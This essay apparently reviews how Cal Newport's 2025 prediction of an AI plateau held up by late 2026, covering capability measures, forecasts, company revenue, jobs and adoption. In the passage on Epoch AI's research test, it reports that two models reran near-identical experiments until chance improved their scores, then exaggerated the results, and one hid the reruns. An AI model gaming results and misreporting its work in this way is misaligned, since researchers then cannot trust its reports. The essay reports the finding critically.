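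The pace is clearer in software. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. After GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt had expected a doubling about every 170 days, which would have brought the horizon to roughly 15 hours by November. The comparison is only approximate because METR had changed its tasks since testing GPT-5.

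Individual estimates of this kind are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, a METR researcher gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes but could plausibly be anywhere from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The researcher was more confident about the long-run rate of growth, because an error of an hour or two matters little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours.

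AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

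### Are the gains still narrow?

Newport's best argument was about work that a computer can't check, which includes most office work. METR's November report included some open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness is not fixed.

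Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could carry out a research project from start to finish. Each had to invent a post-training method that would match one from a recent paper it had not seen, with 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

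Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and then exaggerated their results. Sol did not mention the reruns. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but apparently because it had learned the human method from its training data. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye noted that the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. Still, a researcher who has to recheck everything an AI system reports saves much less time than its output would suggest.

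Tests on ordinary office work gave a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newport had said on NPR that language models were not reliable enough to take control of software and do general business tasks. Models are now much better at using software than that remark implied, but Hong's result supports him on business tasks.

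OpenAI's records of its own research show that the models' abilities are uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". It could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. Two months later, OpenAI published more detailed figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

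*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam looked at the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. For the best models in September 2026, a projection from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared benchmark and internal figures for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

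Some of the gap comes from the projection. Todd reports that METR's 80 percent horizon had reached three hours in April 2026 and seemed likely to reach about six by the end of the year. OpenAI's 12 minutes is 15 to 30 times shorter than these figures. Naam's critics also suggested that Anthropic might be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible. A large gap probably remains after these corrections, since real work involves unclear goals and background knowledge that benchmark tasks leave out. But a gap at one moment is compatible with fast progress, and Naam described the models' abilities as impressive.

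### How the forecasts fared

Todd scored predictions made over the previous eighteen months and found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

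Todd forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes solution came in 2026.

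Most of these measures are benchmarks, which favour checkable work, so the scores are weaker evidence about the open-ended tasks on which Newport's argument was strongest. Forecasters also sometimes overcorrected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March a new model had reached about 12 hours and the forecast already looked much too low. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though on a harder set of tasks.

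The AI Futures Project had made a much bolder forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75 percent. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, for example, had reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, compared with the 85 percent the scenario had predicted. These results count against the most aggressive timetable, but three-quarters of that pace is far faster than the gradual improvement Newport described.

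### Newport's position in September 2026

By then, Newport no longer based his argument on a slowdown. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026), he responded to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. He thought they were really talking about agents, in which an ordinary program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers were using such agents every day, he wrote, mostly without danger. He objected to agents that companies equip with hacking tools and few safety checks, then leave running unsupervised for days.

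Newport still did not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities were too "jagged and limited". The failures at open-ended research partly support that view, although they can't show how long the weakness will last. But he argued that an agent doesn't need superintelligence to do enormous harm, and called on Anthropic and OpenAI to stop making this type of agent more powerful.

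## Have AI's economic and social effects been as modest as the essay suggested?

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment, which fits the future Newport described. The AI business, however, had already outgrown the forecasts in his essay. Newport gave no figure of his own, but Ed Zitron told him that generative AI was "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market", and Gary Marcus put it at fifty billion dollars, "maybe a hundred". Neither gave a date or defined the market.

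### The size of the market

AI companies describe their sales in two ways that are easy to confuse. Revenue is what a company earned over a past period. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is its sales over a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $1 billion in October has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the other eleven months.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes Anthropic's quarterly revenue from the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) relies on an unofficial source. The two earlier OpenAI figures below are calculated from the growth rates in that article.

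| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.8 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

The run rates come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* and *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*.

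Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's second and third quarters bring the total to about $50 billion. The two companies therefore reached Zitron's figure by the end of September, without counting OpenAI's first quarter or any sales by Google, Microsoft and the rest of the industry. If both kept up their latest pace through December, their 2026 revenue would total more than $80 billion. That is still within Marcus's range, but their combined run rate of $131 billion is well above it.

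But growth was slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. OpenAI's run rate had not moved for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its projections. The two companies' combined run rate was still just over an eighth of the trillion-dollar market that Zitron dismissed.

Zitron has since lowered his estimate. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* quotes him telling Vanity Fair that language models were "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without "all of the insane financialization". If he meant that investors' money was paying for much of the demand, revenue figures alone don't disprove his estimate. But for it to be right, about three-quarters of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current sales would have to depend on that money.

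Zitron's record gives little reason to trust the estimate. The programmer Dan Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to and dropped the predictions that no outcome could disprove. Most of the rest were wrong. In 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 percent that year and again the next. He thought Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but the chatbot reached 750 million. Luu also describes a spreadsheet that Zitron used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that it counted ten days of March twice, left out other days and treated two months as one.

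ChatGPT compiled the list, so it is not a random sample, and Luu expected the review to contain errors. Luu also rejected some of the criticism of Zitron. Critics had accused him of wrongly predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but he had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money.

### Spending and returns

The essay's warning about investment has held up better. Newport reported Zitron's calculation that the seven largest American technology companies had spent $560 billion on AI-related capital projects in eighteen months, while earning about $35 billion from AI. These companies made up roughly 35 percent of the US stock market's value, which meant that many people's pensions depended on them.

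The ratio of $16 spent for every dollar of sales exaggerates the shortfall if sales keep growing, because a data centre can earn money for years after a company builds it. Anthropic was closer to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026, with operating costs of $17.5 billion against revenue of $17 billion. It blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive computing power bought at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes.

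The greater risk is Anthropic's spending commitments, which had reached $900.9 billion by November, about eleven years of revenue at October's pace. The company expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. It can afford that only if its sales keep rising.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel found in November 2026 that investment in AI had surpassed earlier booms. The panel could not yet see the benefits in national economic statistics or in what companies earned from their investment, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of the US stock market's gains in 2025.

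Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, which can shrink while the technology improves, so neither poor returns nor a fall in AI shares would show that AI had stopped improving. Competition can reduce profits, as when Anthropic's price cuts and discounts helped its customers but took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Political opposition can also reduce them, and American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

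A crash could still slow progress by leaving companies with less money for computing power, but existing models would remain. Luu argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, current models would still bring considerable change, and the main difference would be who profited from it.

The AI100 panel did share Newport's doubts about scaling. It thought that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models cost too much. But it still expected progress from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. OpenAI's figures from the same month show pretraining improving faster than before, which suggests that it has not reached its limit.

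### Jobs

The essay predicted only that AI "may not massively disrupt the job market". The AI100 panel found no effect in national statistics, which is consistent with this prediction because mass unemployment would appear there. But national totals can hide harm to particular groups, and much of the debate has been about young graduates.

Many news outlets had blamed AI for a shrinking supply of entry-level jobs. In spring 2026, Newport wrote in *Who Asked For This?* about new figures showing that hiring of American graduates was recovering, and concluded, "I guess AI wasn't actually automating those jobs." The recovery counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI was shrinking entry-level hiring, because AI had become more capable in the meantime. But graduates work in many occupations, and hiring can recover overall while remaining weak in those where AI can do most of the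 work. Newport gave no figures by occupation, so his conclusion went further than his evidence. He also mocked a Wall Street Journal article for suggesting that AI was leading some companies to hire more, when others had blamed it for destroying the same jobs, but both can happen at once in different companies.

The grimmer forecasts have not come true, though some still have time left. Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs runs until about 2030. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would match people at most professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months, or by August 2027 at the latest. But according to Newport, Amodei now says that AI will replace large parts of jobs rather than whole ones, and Sam Altman has said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". Companies' explanations for layoffs are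 unreliable evidence either way. As a reader of Newport's blog pointed out, a struggling company looks better to investors if it says that AI is replacing its staff.

### The occupations Newport named

Newport was right that programming would change dramatically. Luu describes using AI to build an engine for searching text that compiles search patterns into machine code, and then to adapt a popular search tool to run faster with it. The project took minutes of human attention, and Luu estimated that it would probably have cost over a million dollars before language models. A developer commenting on Newport's blog wrote that almost everything about the job had changed in a few years. These are individual accounts, but they fit the rapid gains in software that METR measured.

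Academic research is also changing, most visibly in mathematics, where AI has been solving long-standing open problems. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that they were facing the question of how to adapt before most other fields. The evidence from teaching is more anecdotal. One undergraduate told Newport that some fellow students had not written an essay or report themselves since 2023.

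Newport's suggestion that voice acting and social-media copywriting might essentially disappear is harder to judge, since he didn't say when this would happen or how to measure it. The closest evidence is from video production, where Luu reports that AI-generated footage is upending cheaper kinds of work and expects it to spread to more expensive productions. That is consistent with Newport's suggestion, but it is little evidence of how many voice actors or copywriters still have work.

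### Agents and the office

In December 2025 Newport returned to the subject in a New Yorker article, "Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025". Altman had predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport explains that the prediction seemed reasonable because agents had become very good at programming, and that skill might carry over to other work. It did not carry over, and in one of his examples OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

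Marcus told Newport that agents built on language models would never deliver what the companies had promised, because they were "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thought the industry had overpredicted, but he expected the "Decade of the Agent", which implies that useful agents would come late rather than never. Events over the following year fit Karpathy's view better. By November 2026, The Straits Times cited agents that automate customers' work as one reason for OpenAI's renewed growth. But agents were still too unreliable to replace an employee in the office tasks that Epoch AI tried.

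For his 2026 New Yorker article "Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It", Newport interviewed several small-business owners who used AI heavily. They had it write simple programs that made parts of their work easier, like those Newport had written himself to manage timesheets and track equipment in a summer job at a consulting firm when he was at school. He concluded that AI in these businesses was nothing like the power loom, which made large numbers of workers unnecessary.

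A few small firms can't represent the whole economy. They often have no department to automate, whereas a large company may employ hundreds of people to do similar tasks. Still, the interviews show people keeping their jobs but doing them differently, a change that job counts don't measure.

### Modest effects without a plateau

Newport's scenario assumed that AI would have limited effects because it would improve slowly. A reader of his post on agents suggested another reason. The reader wrote that companies would have to redesign their processes before agents could be of much use, as they had with digital technology, and that the redesign might take decades.

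The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already made a fuller version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In their account, researchers develop a new ability, companies build it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time, and improving the underlying model does not remove the obstacles at the later steps.

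One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make organisations cautious about adopting complex models where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan found that many such fields still used simple statistical methods, decades behind current research.

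Even easy changes can take a surprisingly long time. In September 2025 their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that hardly anyone had been using reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out. Most people had not selected them from the menu, and use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing them automatically.

The newsletter also warned readers against adopting this view out of disappointment with GPT-5. Kapoor and Narayanan expected the effects of AI to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so their argument did not depend on whether a new model was weak or strong.

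More than a year later, after a period of much faster progress, they held to this position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how to speed up drug testing without making it less safe.

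The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had paid too little attention to AI that improves itself. They replied that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the technology, such as trials, regulations and slow-moving institutions. Narayanan has since acknowledged that self-improvement might make AI's future effects very different from its past ones. A more immediate problem for their argument is how quickly companies have started paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year. But buying access to a model is much easier than reorganising a business around it, which may be why the AI100 panel found so little effect on companies' returns.

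Slow adoption is only part of the explanation, because the models remain uneven. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones, and in their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Over the next few years, where organisations are the obstacle, AI's effects will keep growing even if the models stop improving, as companies learn to use what they already have. Where the models are too unreliable, the effects will depend on how soon developers can make them reliable, and the labour market could then change much faster than it has so far.
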